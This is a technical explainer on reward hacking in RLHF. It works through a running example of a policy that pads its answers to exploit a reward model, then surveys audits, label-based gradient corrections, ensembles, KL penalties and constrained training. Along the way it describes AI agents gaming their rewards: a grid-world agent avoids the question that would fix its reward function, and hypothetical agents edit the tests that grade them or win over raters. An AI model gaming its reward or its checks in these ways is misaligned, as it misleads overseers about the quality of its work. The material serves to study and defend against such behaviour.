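The theorem does not cover an ordinary retrained reward model. It assumes that the reward model minimises the policy's expected reward, but ordinary retraining minimises the error in predicting preferences. The extra term for the rule $2.2 - 10p$ was −0.004, even though the rule looks adversarial because it penalises padding.

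A simpler design scores each answer with several frozen reward models and uses the lowest score as that answer's reward. For a given answer, this score doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it is an ordinary fixed reward and needs no additional theorem.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) apply a similar game to learned simulators in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. One player looks for the policy whose value the simulator estimates least accurately, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that error. In their control experiments, this reduced prediction error in the regions that matter for policies by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. They argue that the framework extends to reward hacking in RLHF. In this game the policy is the adversary and the model is the learner, so the worst-case argument would simplify the model's gradient rather than the policy's.

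### A critic fitted to an earlier reward model

Even when the usual policy gradient term is the right target, refitting the reward model can make the estimate of it inaccurate. The critic learned to predict returns under the old reward model, so its predictions are out of date as soon as the new one is used.

This biases the update if the policy trains with bootstrapping, which keeps the old scores in the target. In the earlier example with 100-token answers and $\lambda = 0.95$, the first token determines the answer. The critic has learned to predict 2.0 for padded answers. The developers then repair the reward model, which correctly scores padding at 0.

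Almost none of the surprise of −2.0 at the last token reaches the first, so the update treats the first token as if the padded answer had earned 1.99. In expectation, the update raises that token's logit by 0.026, although under the repaired reward it should lower it by 0.013. Until the critic adjusts to the repaired reward, the policy keeps learning to pad as if the old reward model were still in use.

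Developers can rescore stored answers with the new reward model and refit the critic before resuming policy updates. Temporarily setting both $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to 1 also works, but it adds noise. RLOO and GRPO have no critic to refit, but stored answers scored by the old reward model still need rescoring. The algorithms of Gaur and colleagues and of Saxena and colleagues fit the critic to the current reward parameters as part of each policy update.

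### Is the missing term an error or a safeguard?

For optimisation, leaving out the extra term is a mistake, because the update is then not the gradient of the expected reward, and training can settle on a policy with less reward than another policy would get. In the running example, the omission also lowers the true reward, since the stable policy pads 12% of its answers and the optimal one pads 6%.

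This conclusion reverses if the reward model responds differently. Suppose the reward model initially scores every answer correctly, but exposure to padding raises every answer's score by $2p$, where $p$ is the padded share. The expected reward is now the expected true reward plus $2p$. This is the same function of $\theta$ as in the original example, where only the padded answer earned an undeserved 2.0, so the full gradient equals the original proxy gradient and raises the padded answer's logit.

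The leniency doesn't affect the usual term, because a bonus shared by all answers to a prompt cancels like a baseline. The usual term therefore equals the true gradient, and leaving out the extra term removes all of the gradient bias.

| How the reward model responds to padding | Policy | Padded share | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded score is $2.2 - 10p$ | Stable | 12% | 1.00 | 0.88 |
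| | Optimal | 6% | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Every score rises by $2p$ | Stable | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Optimal | 100% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

"Optimal" here means earning the most proxy reward, including reward that comes from changing the reward model. Whether the extra term helps depends on whether the reward model becomes more or less accurate in response to the policy, which developers rarely know in advance. The reason to leave the term out is that the policy then gets no credit for influencing its own reward.

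*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines such influence precisely for an agent that learns its reward function while acting. The learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment fix the reward function and the agent only finds out what it is. It is unriggable, a weaker condition, if the agent's policy doesn't change the learned reward function on average.

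In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as the reward function. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, since either parent reveals the same fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the process is unriggable, but the choice of parent can still change the outcome. If the mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor, the process is riggable, because the child can choose the reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

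An agent that maximises the reward it ends up with can then choose an action that is worse under both reward functions. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either function. The agent still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way. But unriggability alone doesn't rule out manipulation. Suppose a coin flip decides both which side an agent plays at chess and which side it should want to win. An action that swaps only the goals leaves their average unchanged, so the process is still unriggable. The agent takes that action because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

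They also trained agents in a small grid world. In one version both parents would answer "doctor", but an agent that asked neither stayed evenly split between the two reward functions. The trained agent learned not to ask and went straight to the banker's money, earning a nominal reward of 4.9. Under the reward function that either parent would have given it, it earned −0.1, while an agent that couldn't influence the learning process earned 0.9.

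That second agent used a counterfactual reward, which is the reward the learning process would have produced if a fixed default policy had been acting. A frozen reward model trained on a reference policy's answers is similar, because the current policy can't change it. But the frozen model also keeps scoring padding at 2.0 throughout training. A reward the policy can't influence can still be wrong, and retraining it to fix the error lets the policy influence it again. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

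Dropping the extra term protects only against influence that takes effect between updates. If an agent with tools can edit the tests that will grade its code, or can win over a rater before the rating, the higher score is a consequence of its actions, and the usual term reinforces those actions like any others. The grid-world agents learned to avoid the question through ordinary Q-learning, because the question and the reward came in the same episode.

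Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse this kind of influence in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, and describe design principles that together stop either from being a useful way for the agent to get reward. The designs have to specify which reward function is used to evaluate which consequences, and leaving a term out of the gradient doesn't specify this.

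The protection can also disappear without any change to the policy update, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learning algorithm doesn't respond to it, and they built small tests for whether it stays hidden.

One test is a repeated prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1. The agent first trained by REINFORCE with $\gamma = 0$, so each update counted only the immediate reward, and it learned to defect, as intended. The next experiment added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although every individual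 update still ignored future rewards. Selection favoured learners that had happened to cooperate earlier, because this raised their later rewards.

This can also happen without selection. Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$ and no outer loop kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that mostly repeats itself tends to cooperate just after cooperating, so its estimates credit the current move with a reward that came from the previous one.

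In a toy news recommender, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed the users' interests faster and further, which made their clicks easier to predict. The shift was greater only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. The proposed remedy rotates learners through different copies of the environment, so no learner benefits from its own earlier influence. It mostly worked in small tests, but not in the recommender.

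Developers of language models run outer loops like this whenever they compare several runs and keep the best. If each run has its own retrained reward model and the developers rank runs by final proxy reward, they select for the total effect, including each run's influence on its reward model. With the lenient reward model above, a run that drifted into padding would finish with a score of 2.0 and one that did not would finish with 1.0, so the developers would keep the padded one.

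## Use true labels to measure and correct the bias

The developers in that example kept the worse run, and they could not have learned this from its training logs, which contain only the sampled answers, their proxy rewards, and numbers calculated from these. The original reward model scores padded answers 2.0. Whether padding is worthless or deserves that score, the policy draws the same answers with the same probabilities and receives the same proxy rewards. The advantages, critic targets and gradients therefore have the same distribution in both cases, although the gradient bias has a length of 0.049 if padding is worthless and zero if it deserves the score. Developers need information about the true reward to distinguish the two cases.

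The usual training charts can't show whether the true reward is improving. In the natural-gradient run, average training reward kept rising after the true reward had started to fall. Critic loss measures only how well the critic predicts proxy returns. GRPO rescales its advantages to the same mean and spread in every group, whatever the rewards were. Gradient variance and gradient norm describe the proxy gradient. Answer length and KL divergence don't depend on the reward, but they show only that the answers have changed, not whether they are better.

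### Audit the current policy's answers

An audit compares proxy rewards with trusted labels on the answers that the policy produces now:

1. Pick training prompts at random and draw at least two answers to each from the current policy, with the sampling settings used in training.
2. Have people, or a check that plays no part in training, give each answer a true reward without seeing its proxy reward.
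3. For each prompt, calculate the covariance between the two rewards across its answers, then average over prompts.
4. Calculate the share of same-prompt pairs that the reward model ranks in the right order.
5. Repeat as the policy changes.

For a prompt with $m$ answers, the covariance estimate is

$$\hat c(x) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(r^*_i - \bar r^*\big)\big(\tilde r_i - \bar{\tilde r}\big)$$

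where the bars are means over that prompt's answers. Under natural-gradient flow on a tabular policy, this covariance is the rate at which the true reward rises, so a negative value means that the true reward is falling. For a language model, whose answers share parameters, it is only a rough guide.

The within-prompt covariance matters because a pooled correlation can be misleading. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a mean of 1 for both rewards, and half are hard, with a mean of 0. Within each prompt, the two rewards vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Pooling all the answers gives a correlation of 0.96, yet the reward model is useless for ranking the answers to any one prompt. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a real case from Landesberg (2026). On 5,000 prompts with four answers each, the overall correlation between a judge's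 scores and the labels badly overstated how useful the judge was for picking the best answer to a given prompt.

Measured ranking accuracy also goes out of date as the policy changes. In the three-answer example, the reward model correctly ranks 91% of pairs of different answers under the starting policy, 76% at $t = 1$ and 48% at $t = 2$. Its accuracy on the original test set would stay at 91%.

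Developers can reuse old labels to a limited extent. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) refits the reward model on old comparisons, weighting each by how much more likely it is under the current policy than under the one that generated it. The same weights would work in an audit, but by $t = 2$ in the example, 1,000 labels from the starting policy would be only as informative as about 320 new ones.

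The labels don't have to be perfect. Independent random mistakes leave the expected covariance unchanged, but they make the reward error look larger than it is. Afrin and Shihab suggest labelling each answer in two ways whose mistakes are unrelated, such as an exact check and a separate judge. Each label gives an estimate of the reward error, and the label noise cancels in the covariance between the two estimates. This doesn't help with mistakes that the labels share with the reward model. If the labellers overrate padded answers as much as the reward model does, the audit won't detect the error.

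A learned reward is easier to audit when an answer key exists. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a judge's probabilities as the reward, and labelled all 25,600 answers in each run using an answer key that the judge had no access to. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps. That is a good sign, but an average can hide errors that offset each other. The judge also scored the correct answer higher in about 96% of pairs containing one correct and one wrong answer. If those pairs mix prompts, some of that figure may come from the judge giving higher scores to answers on easy problems.

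### How many labels an audit needs

If a trick appears in a share $q$ of answers, the chance that $n$ independent answers include no example is $(1-q)^n$. For a 95% chance of at least one example, the audit needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

| Share of answers with the trick | Labels for one example | Labels for five examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 9,150 |
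| 2% (start of training) | 149 | about 455 |
| 6.5% (peak of true reward) | 45 | about 140 |
| 22% ($t = 2$) | 13 | about 40 |

Finding five examples of padding is a more realistic goal than finding one, because a single odd answer is easy to dismiss. By the time padding is common enough for 45 labels to catch it once, the true reward has already peaked.

A small audit can miss the reward model's errors. With 50 labels at the start of training, there is a 36% chance that the sample contains no padded answer. The audit would then show no reward error, a correlation of 1 and perfect ranking accuracy.

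The formula also assumes independent samples. If the trick works only on certain kinds of prompt, 16 answers to each of ten prompts are closer to ten samples than to 160. It is usually better to spend the same budget on two answers to each of many prompts, since two are enough to estimate the covariance.

### A corrected gradient

The labels can also correct the update itself. Suppose the developers label $n$ answers and score another $N$ answers with the reward model alone. With $s_i$ for the score function of answer $i$, the estimator is

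$$\hat g_\lambda = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r^*_i\, s_i + \lambda\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde r_j\, s_j - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde r_i\, s_i\Big)$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the estimator is the proxy gradient on many answers plus the gradient of true minus proxy reward on a few. At $\lambda = 0$, it uses only the true labels. Both averages in the bracket estimate the proxy gradient, so the bracket has expected value zero and the estimator's expected value is the true gradient.

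Statisticians call this construction prediction-powered inference. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes for the simpler task of estimating an average, the result is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, however bad the predictions are. For a policy gradient, that requires the following:

- All the answers come from the current policy, on prompts from the same distribution.
- The developers choose which answers to label at random, or with known probabilities that they correct for.
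- For any given answer, the label equals the true reward on average, up to a constant for each prompt.
- The reward model didn't train on the labelled answers. Otherwise its errors on them would be unusually small.
- The weight $\lambda$ doesn't depend on the labels in the current batch.

Each reward can have its own baseline, provided that the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled answer. For GRPO, *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) normalises the true and proxy rewards separately and then combines the gradients, because mixing the rewards first and normalising once gives a different update. The corrected estimate is then unbiased for the update that GRPO would make with true labels, but that update isn't exactly the true gradient.

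To find the best weight, let $V^*$ and $\tilde V$ be the single-answer variances of the true-label and proxy gradient estimates, and $C$ their covariance on the same answer. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_\lambda) = \frac{V^* - 2\lambda C + \lambda^2 \tilde V}{n} + \frac{\lambda^2 \tilde V}{N}, \qquad \lambda^{\text{best}} = \frac{N}{N+n}\cdot\frac{C}{\tilde V}$$

With unlimited proxy-scored answers and the best weight, the variance falls by a fraction $C^2/(V^*\tilde V)$, the squared correlation between the two gradient estimates.

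### When the correction doesn't pay

In the three-answer example, full correction ($\lambda = 1$) is worse than using true labels alone. With mean baselines and unlimited proxy-scored answers, its variance per labelled answer is 0.116, compared with 0.034 for true labels alone, so it needs about 3.4 times as many labels for the same precision. Nearly all of its variance comes from the padded answer, which is absent from most small samples and has an error of 2.0 when it appears.

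Tuning the weight $\lambda$ lowers the variance by only 3% here. The covariance $C$ is negative, so the best weight is about −0.13. If $\lambda$ has to be between 0 and 1, the best choice is 0.

A small, common error gives the opposite result. If the reward model scored the plain answer 0.6 instead of 0.5 and got the other two right, the correction's variance would be about 0.0008. With enough proxy-scored answers, one label would then give as precise an estimate as about 40 labels used alone. So the correction works well when the reward model is slightly wrong everywhere, but badly when it is right almost everywhere, which is the case a policy can exploit most.

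Frankel and colleagues argue that insisting on an unbiased estimate is the mistake. Their estimator, ABC, has two weights:

$$\hat g = (1-a-b)\,\tilde g_n + a\, g^*_n + b\,\tilde g_N$$

Here $g^*_n$ and $\tilde g_n$ are the true-label and proxy gradients on the labelled answers, and $\tilde g_N$ is the proxy gradient on the others. The estimate keeps a fraction $1-a$ of the gradient bias, and setting $a = 1$ recovers the unbiased estimators above. Let $B$ be the length of the gradient bias and $S = V^* - C^2/\tilde V$. With unlimited proxy-scored answers, the best choice is

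$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

which relies more on true labels as the bias or the number of labels grows. In the example, the mean squared errors relative to the true gradient are as follows.

| Labelled answers | Proxy alone | True labels alone | Full correction ($\lambda = 1$) | Best ABC weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0024 | 0.0084 | 0.0289 | 0.0019 |
| 14 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 | 0.0083 | 0.0012 |
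| 100 | 0.0024 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 |

Fourteen true labels are as good as unlimited proxy rewards, and using both together cuts the error in half. But each update needs new true labels.

The last column also assumes that the developers know $B$. They actually have to estimate it from the labelled answers, and with 14 labels there is a 75% chance that none of those answers is padded. When that happens, the two rewards agree on every labelled answer, so the estimated bias is zero and the formula sets $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, which gives the uncorrected proxy gradient.

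### Evidence from evaluation and training

The clearest evidence for this kind of correction comes from evaluation. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) estimates how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. A judging model scores every pair of answers, and people label a random subset. The method adjusts the average human label by how much the judge's average score on that subset differs from its average on all pairs.

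The share of human labels saved equals the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. On Chatbot Arena, a public collection of human preferences, using GPT-4 as the judge saved 12.2% of the labels, as did using an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Another reward model of the same size saved 8.3% as released and 24.8% after fine-tuning on human labels for other models' answers. Repeatedly resampling the data confirmed that the actual savings matched the predicted ones. Even the largest saving is modest, and it applies to estimating a win rate, which is a single number, while a gradient has a component for every parameter.

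Frankel and colleagues cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. This is also the case where larger savings would be most useful.

*Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to gradients, but for supervised training, where the examples don't depend on the model being trained. A fixed teacher model labels the unlabelled data. On regression and classification tasks, the method beat ordinary training on the teacher's labels when the teacher did badly on a subgroup.

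They also derive a formula for the best weight, but it minimises only an upper bound on the variance and always gives a positive weight. In the three-answer example it gives about 0.23, which raises the variance 21% above that of true labels alone. Their algorithm instead adjusts $\lambda$ during training to reduce the squared length of the gradient estimate, which for a fixed policy is equivalent to reducing the estimate's variance.

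Most of Frankel and colleagues' experiments are also supervised. They trained a reward model on 80,000 preference pairs, kept the human label on a small share and simulated a teacher by randomly flipping labels. With 1% human labels and 20% flips, ranking accuracy was 77% with ABC-Align, 70% with Shoham and colleagues' method and 64% with human labels alone. They also tested direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on stored comparisons without sampling from it. With 5% human labels and 10% flips, the accuracies were 72%, 69% and 64%, in the same order.

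Some of the gain may not come from the teacher's judgments. In one test, the teacher was a randomly initialised reward model that agreed with people 50% of the time, no better than chance. ABC-Align still reached 71%, against 66% for human labels alone. The teacher's scores contained no information about preferences, so the extra five points probably come from a side effect such as smaller, less noisy updates.

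Only one of their experiments tests the correction on a policy gradient. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on grade-school mathematics, with eight answers per prompt. An exact check of the answer supplied the true reward on 5%, 10% or 30% of prompts, and a noisier reward model scored the rest. ABC-Align solved 72.1% of held-out problems with 5% labelled and 75.2% with 30%. Shoham and colleagues' unbiased correction was 1.5 to 2 points behind, and both methods beat using true labels alone or simply pooling the two kinds of reward. The experiment computes the weights from the same batch it applies them to, so the error formula for the intended update does not quite describe the actual one. The result shows better use of scarce labels on one task, but it doesn't show that the correction stops a policy from exploiting the reward model.

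Other methods mix the two kinds of reward without subtracting anything. *TraPO* (2025) scores outputs on labelled prompts against known answers, and outputs on unlabelled prompts by how well the policy's outputs agree with each other. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) focuses on choosing which prompts to label. The labelled prompts keep the policy from learning only to agree with itself, but mixing reduces the bias without removing it. If a random 10% of prompts have true labels and all prompts count equally, 90% of the gradient bias remains.

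### Label the answers most likely to be wrong

Random labelling wastes most of its budget in the three-answer example, since 98% of answers have no reward error. The alternative is to label suspicious answers more often and correct for having done so. If the developers score $M$ answers and label answer $j$ with probability $\pi_j$, the estimator is

$$\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[\tilde r_j - b + \frac{\xi_j}{\pi_j}\big(r^*_j - \tilde r_j\big)\Big]s_j$$

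where $b$ is a baseline and $\xi_j$ is 1 for a labelled answer and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $\pi_j$ keeps the estimate unbiased as long as every answer has some chance of getting a label.

Suppose the developers score 1,000 answers, then label every answer that scores 2.0 and a random 2% of the others. That takes about 40 labels. Because the unlabelled answers have no reward error, the estimate is as precise as if people had labelled all 1,000.

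It makes sense to look for errors among high-scoring answers, since under natural-gradient flow only answers with scores above the mean become more likely. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, likewise recommends tracking examples with unusually high reward but weak independent support. However, if the errors are elsewhere, dividing by a small $\pi_j$ magnifies the few that are found and makes the estimate very noisy.

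Earlier methods made the labelling probability proportional to the model's uncertainty, which works badly if the uncertainty estimates are poor. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) introduces a method that instead learns a smooth curve from uncertainty to labelling probability, chosen to minimise the variance of the final estimate. In a study of chest X-rays, OPAL was as precise as using nearly three times as many randomly chosen labels without predictions. That study estimated a statistic on fixed data, whereas a policy in training would keep changing which answers are likely to be wrong.

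### Disagreement among reward models

Running several reward models on the same answers costs no labels, and disagreement between them is evidence that at least one is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. Afrin and Shihab split each reward model's error into a part $c$ that all the models share and an independent part $u_j$ of its own. For $J$ models with equal variances,

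$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Disagreement here is the variance of the models' scores for one answer, which doesn't contain $c$. Suppose four reward models have errors with variance 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the disagreement is 0.375 and the mean score's error has variance 0.625. If the correlation is 0.9, the errors are more alike, so the disagreement falls to 0.075 and the panel looks more reliable, even though the variance of the mean score's error rises to 0.925.

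Adding models doesn't solve this. At a correlation of 0.5, even infinitely many models leave an error variance of 0.5. Afrin and Shihab show that when a system picks the highest-scoring of $K$ answers, the score overstates quality on average by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ plus a constant that depends on the prompt, where $v$ is essentially this variance. Going from four models to infinitely many lowers that limit by only about 11%.

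They also prove that no analysis of the scores can reveal the shared part of the models' errors, because adding any quantity to an answer's true reward and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores the same. This is the earlier argument about training logs, applied to several proxies instead of one. If four reward models all score the padded answer 2.0, their disagreement is zero, so a penalty on disagreement would not change that score.

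In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average judgement of four language models from different developers, one of which was the model being trained. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The reward curve was smoother than with a single judge, which would make the run look healthier than it was.

Disagreement might still help developers decide which answers to label, but the evidence for this is poor. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which reward models trained on comparisons chosen by disagreement did no better than those trained on comparisons chosen at random. In the same study, the models' estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to their actual errors.

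## Restrain the policy or repair the reward model

Once an audit shows that the reward model overrates padded answers, developers can limit how far the policy moves towards those answers or change the scores. Limiting the policy takes few new labels, but it leaves the reward error in place and also slows the policy's movement towards good answers. Changing the scores can remove the error, but it usually takes labels or extra reward models, and the new scores will contain errors too.

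### The KL penalty and early stopping

A KL penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, not on whether it moved because of reward error or a real improvement. If padding deserved its score of 2.0, the same penalty would lead to the same policy.

In the three-answer example, a penalty weight of 1 gives a true reward of 0.649, up from 0.630 at the start. Halving the weight lowers the true reward to 0.596, while doubling it gives 0.644, so here a penalty that is too strong does less harm than one that is too weak. The penalty prevents most of the damage from exploiting the reward model, but no weight gives a true reward above 0.649, which is only about 5% of the way from the starting policy's reward to the best possible one.

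Early stopping has the same ceiling, because it picks from the same policies. It also requires the developers to know when to stop. The direct method is to collect fresh human ratings throughout training and stop when they fall, which *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes as simple but expensive. In the example, the true reward drops by 0.052 between its peak and $t = 2$, when 22% of answers are padded. Individual true rewards vary so much that the developers would need about 340 ratings at each of these two points for the drop to be twice its standard error. They would discover the padding much sooner by reading the answers to look for a specific trick.

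Stopping training at a preset KL divergence requires no ratings. But Gao and colleagues found that the safe divergence depends on the size of the reward model and on the optimisation method, so a limit that worked in one run may not work in another.

### Why some developers drop the penalty

If the reward is accurate, the penalty has little damage to prevent and mostly holds back improvement. If the reward model in the example had scored all three answers correctly, a penalty weight of 1 would have stopped the policy at a true reward of 0.69, while an unpenalised run would have approached 1.0.

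This is roughly the situation on mathematics problems whose final answers can be checked exactly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result, and that some developers have therefore stopped using it on tasks that are checked automatically. Its examples are GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two language models from 2025. The developers of Kimi K2, another language model, kept the penalty.

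Their own experiments show that the penalty can lower accuracy. They trained two Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K with an exact check and some extra reward for correct formatting. The 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1% accuracy without the penalty and 44.2% with it. The difference was small for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which reached 72.9% without the penalty and 72.4% with it.

The case for dropping the penalty depends on the check being hard to exploit. If unit tests accept incorrect programs, or a language model does the checking, the policy has something to exploit again.

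### Score uncertain answers conservatively

A KL penalty treats all unfamiliar answers alike. A more selective remedy is to lower the scores that the reward model is unsure about. The usual way to do this is to train $K$ reward models and subtract a multiple $c$ of their variance from their mean:

$$r_{\text{cons}}(x,y) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \tilde r_k(x,y) - c\,\mathrm{Var}_k\big[\tilde r_k(x,y)\big]$$

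Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) trained policies on ensembles of reward models that differed in the random seeds used for pretraining or fine-tuning. Both groups got better policies this way than by training on one reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues wrote in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

Choosing $c$ is difficult because the penalty can be too weak or too strong. Suppose four reward models all give the plain answer 0.5. They score the padded answer 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the thorough answer 0.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.8. The means are 2.0 and 1.0, as before, and the variances are 2.5 and 0.34. If $c$ is below about 0.46, the padded answer still has the highest score. If $c$ is above about 1.47, the thorough answer scores less than the plain one. Training then leads to plain answers only, with a true reward of 0.5, which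 is lower than before training. Scores for good answers that are rare in the comparison data are often uncertain too, so a large penalty suppresses these answers along with the bad ones.

And because the penalty relies on disagreement, no value of $c$ helps with an error that all the reward models share.

Ensembles are also expensive, because every reward model has to be in memory and has to score every answer. Some developers train small adapters on top of one shared network to save memory, but each adapter still has to score each answer. Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a single reward model instead. Its last layer turns an internal representation of the prompt and answer, the embedding $e(x,y)$, into a score. They measure how well the comparison data covered the direction of that embedding:

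$$u(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1} e(x,y)}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_{i} e_i e_i^\top$$

The sum runs over all the answers in the comparison data, $b$ sets the confidence level, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes $M$ invertible. If the comparison data contain many embeddings similar to a new answer's, $M$ is large in that direction and the uncertainty is small. Developers can compute $M^{-1}$ once before training, so each answer needs little extra computation.

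Suppose each of the three answers has its own embedding direction, and people have compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the starting policy. With $\lambda = 1$, the padded answer's uncertainty is then about six times the plain answer's. But $u$ measures only how much data there is. If raters consistently prefer padding, more comparisons will shrink the uncertainty without correcting the error.

Zhang and colleagues prove that $u$, plus a constant, bounds the reward error with high probability, but the proof assumes an infinitely wide network. They train the policy against the worst last layer within the confidence region, and Danskin's theorem covers this kind of worst-case reward. The same last layer must score all answers, so the method can't assume the worst about each one separately. They prove that it is less pessimistic than penalising each answer by its own uncertainty. To keep the method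 from becoming too cautious, they measure the policy's worst-case reward relative to that of acceptable reference answers. In human-assisted evaluation on a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset, they report better results than standard PPO and earlier uncertainty penalties.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines two kinds of uncertainty, shrinking the reward when the value estimates in an ensemble disagree or when annotators disagree. It reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in grid worlds and simulated robot control, using three synthetic annotators instead of people.

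This is weak evidence for language models, and the method depends on an assumption that often fails. Singha assumes that the expected size of the reward error is at most some increasing function of the two uncertainties, which rules out confident, unanimous mistakes. Her set-up also treats each annotation as a noisy reading of the proxy reward, so the spread among annotators reflects only noise around the proxy, not the proxy's distance from the true reward.

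### Hold each reward at the level where it stops helping

Developers often add up several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each may stop tracking quality at a different level, so no single time to stop training suits them all. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore look for each reward's *proxy point*, the level above which increasing that reward lowers the true reward, and train the policy to reach that level and stay there.

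Their best method moves the policy as little as possible while holding each reward $r_i$ at its threshold $\theta_i$:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] = \theta_i \text{ for every } i$$

The algorithm gives each reward a multiplier $\mu_i$, which it raises when the reward is below its threshold and lowers when the reward is above it. The policy update weights each reward by its multiplier, so the developers don't have to fix the weights in advance.

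In the tabular case, the solution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp\big(\sum_i \mu_i r_i\big)$. With one reward, this is the same set of policies that a KL penalty gives. In the three-answer example, the best threshold would therefore be a mean proxy reward of 0.78, which would again yield a true reward of 0.649. The method can do better when there are several rewards with different errors. With three answers, two rewards that aren't shifted or rescaled copies of each other can produce any policy that gives every answer some probability, if the multipliers may be negative. The difficulty is then finding the right thresholds, which requires measuring the true reward.

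Moskovitz and colleagues tested this by having GPT-2, a small language model, write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent. The average of several other automatic measures served as the true reward. When they first trained policies on each reward alone, the true reward rose and then fell. The proxy points from these separate runs were misleading because the two rewards were correlated. Fitting a surface to the combined results gave a different pair of thresholds, which worked better.

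With those thresholds, the constrained method beat PPO with fixed reward weights, after about ten preliminary runs for each method. It remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. Thresholds 10% too high or too low gave worse results. A variant that maximised the rewards subject to upper limits was less stable and did worse than the other constrained methods.

To avoid the preliminary runs, they also adjusted the thresholds within a single run, using occasional measurements of the true reward. This saved a lot of computation, although in one run the search settled on a local optimum. They caution that a search is fairly likely to start near a good pair of thresholds when there are only two rewards and the workable range is narrow.

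### Collect comparisons from the current policy

Restraining the policy leaves the padded answer's score at 2.0. The most direct way to correct that score is to have people compare the policy's current answers, then refit the reward model to their comparisons.

Fresh comparisons are more useful because more of them bear on padding. Among pairs from the starting policy, 3.9% compare a padded answer with a different one. The share rises to 13% at $t = 1$ and 34% at $t = 2$, so 1,000 new comparisons at $t = 2$ would include about 340 such pairs, compared with 39 from the starting policy.

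The main drawback of repairing the reward model is that the developers have to pay for new labels and wait for them. They then have to rescore stored answers and refit the critic. Retraining can also overcorrect, as in the earlier example where the policy alternated between padding every answer and padding none. If the raters themselves like padding, a reward model retrained on their labels will still score padded answers too highly.

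The source of the new labels matters. *RLHF Workflow*, a 2024 recipe for training in rounds, uses a pretrained reward model to choose between new answers, so each round adds current answers but no human judgements. A method by Lang and colleagues, also from 2024, gets its labels from the policy. It samples ten answers to each prompt and groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group has enough members, the method prefers an answer from that group to one from another. Once most answers share a flaw, this rule would reward the flaw.

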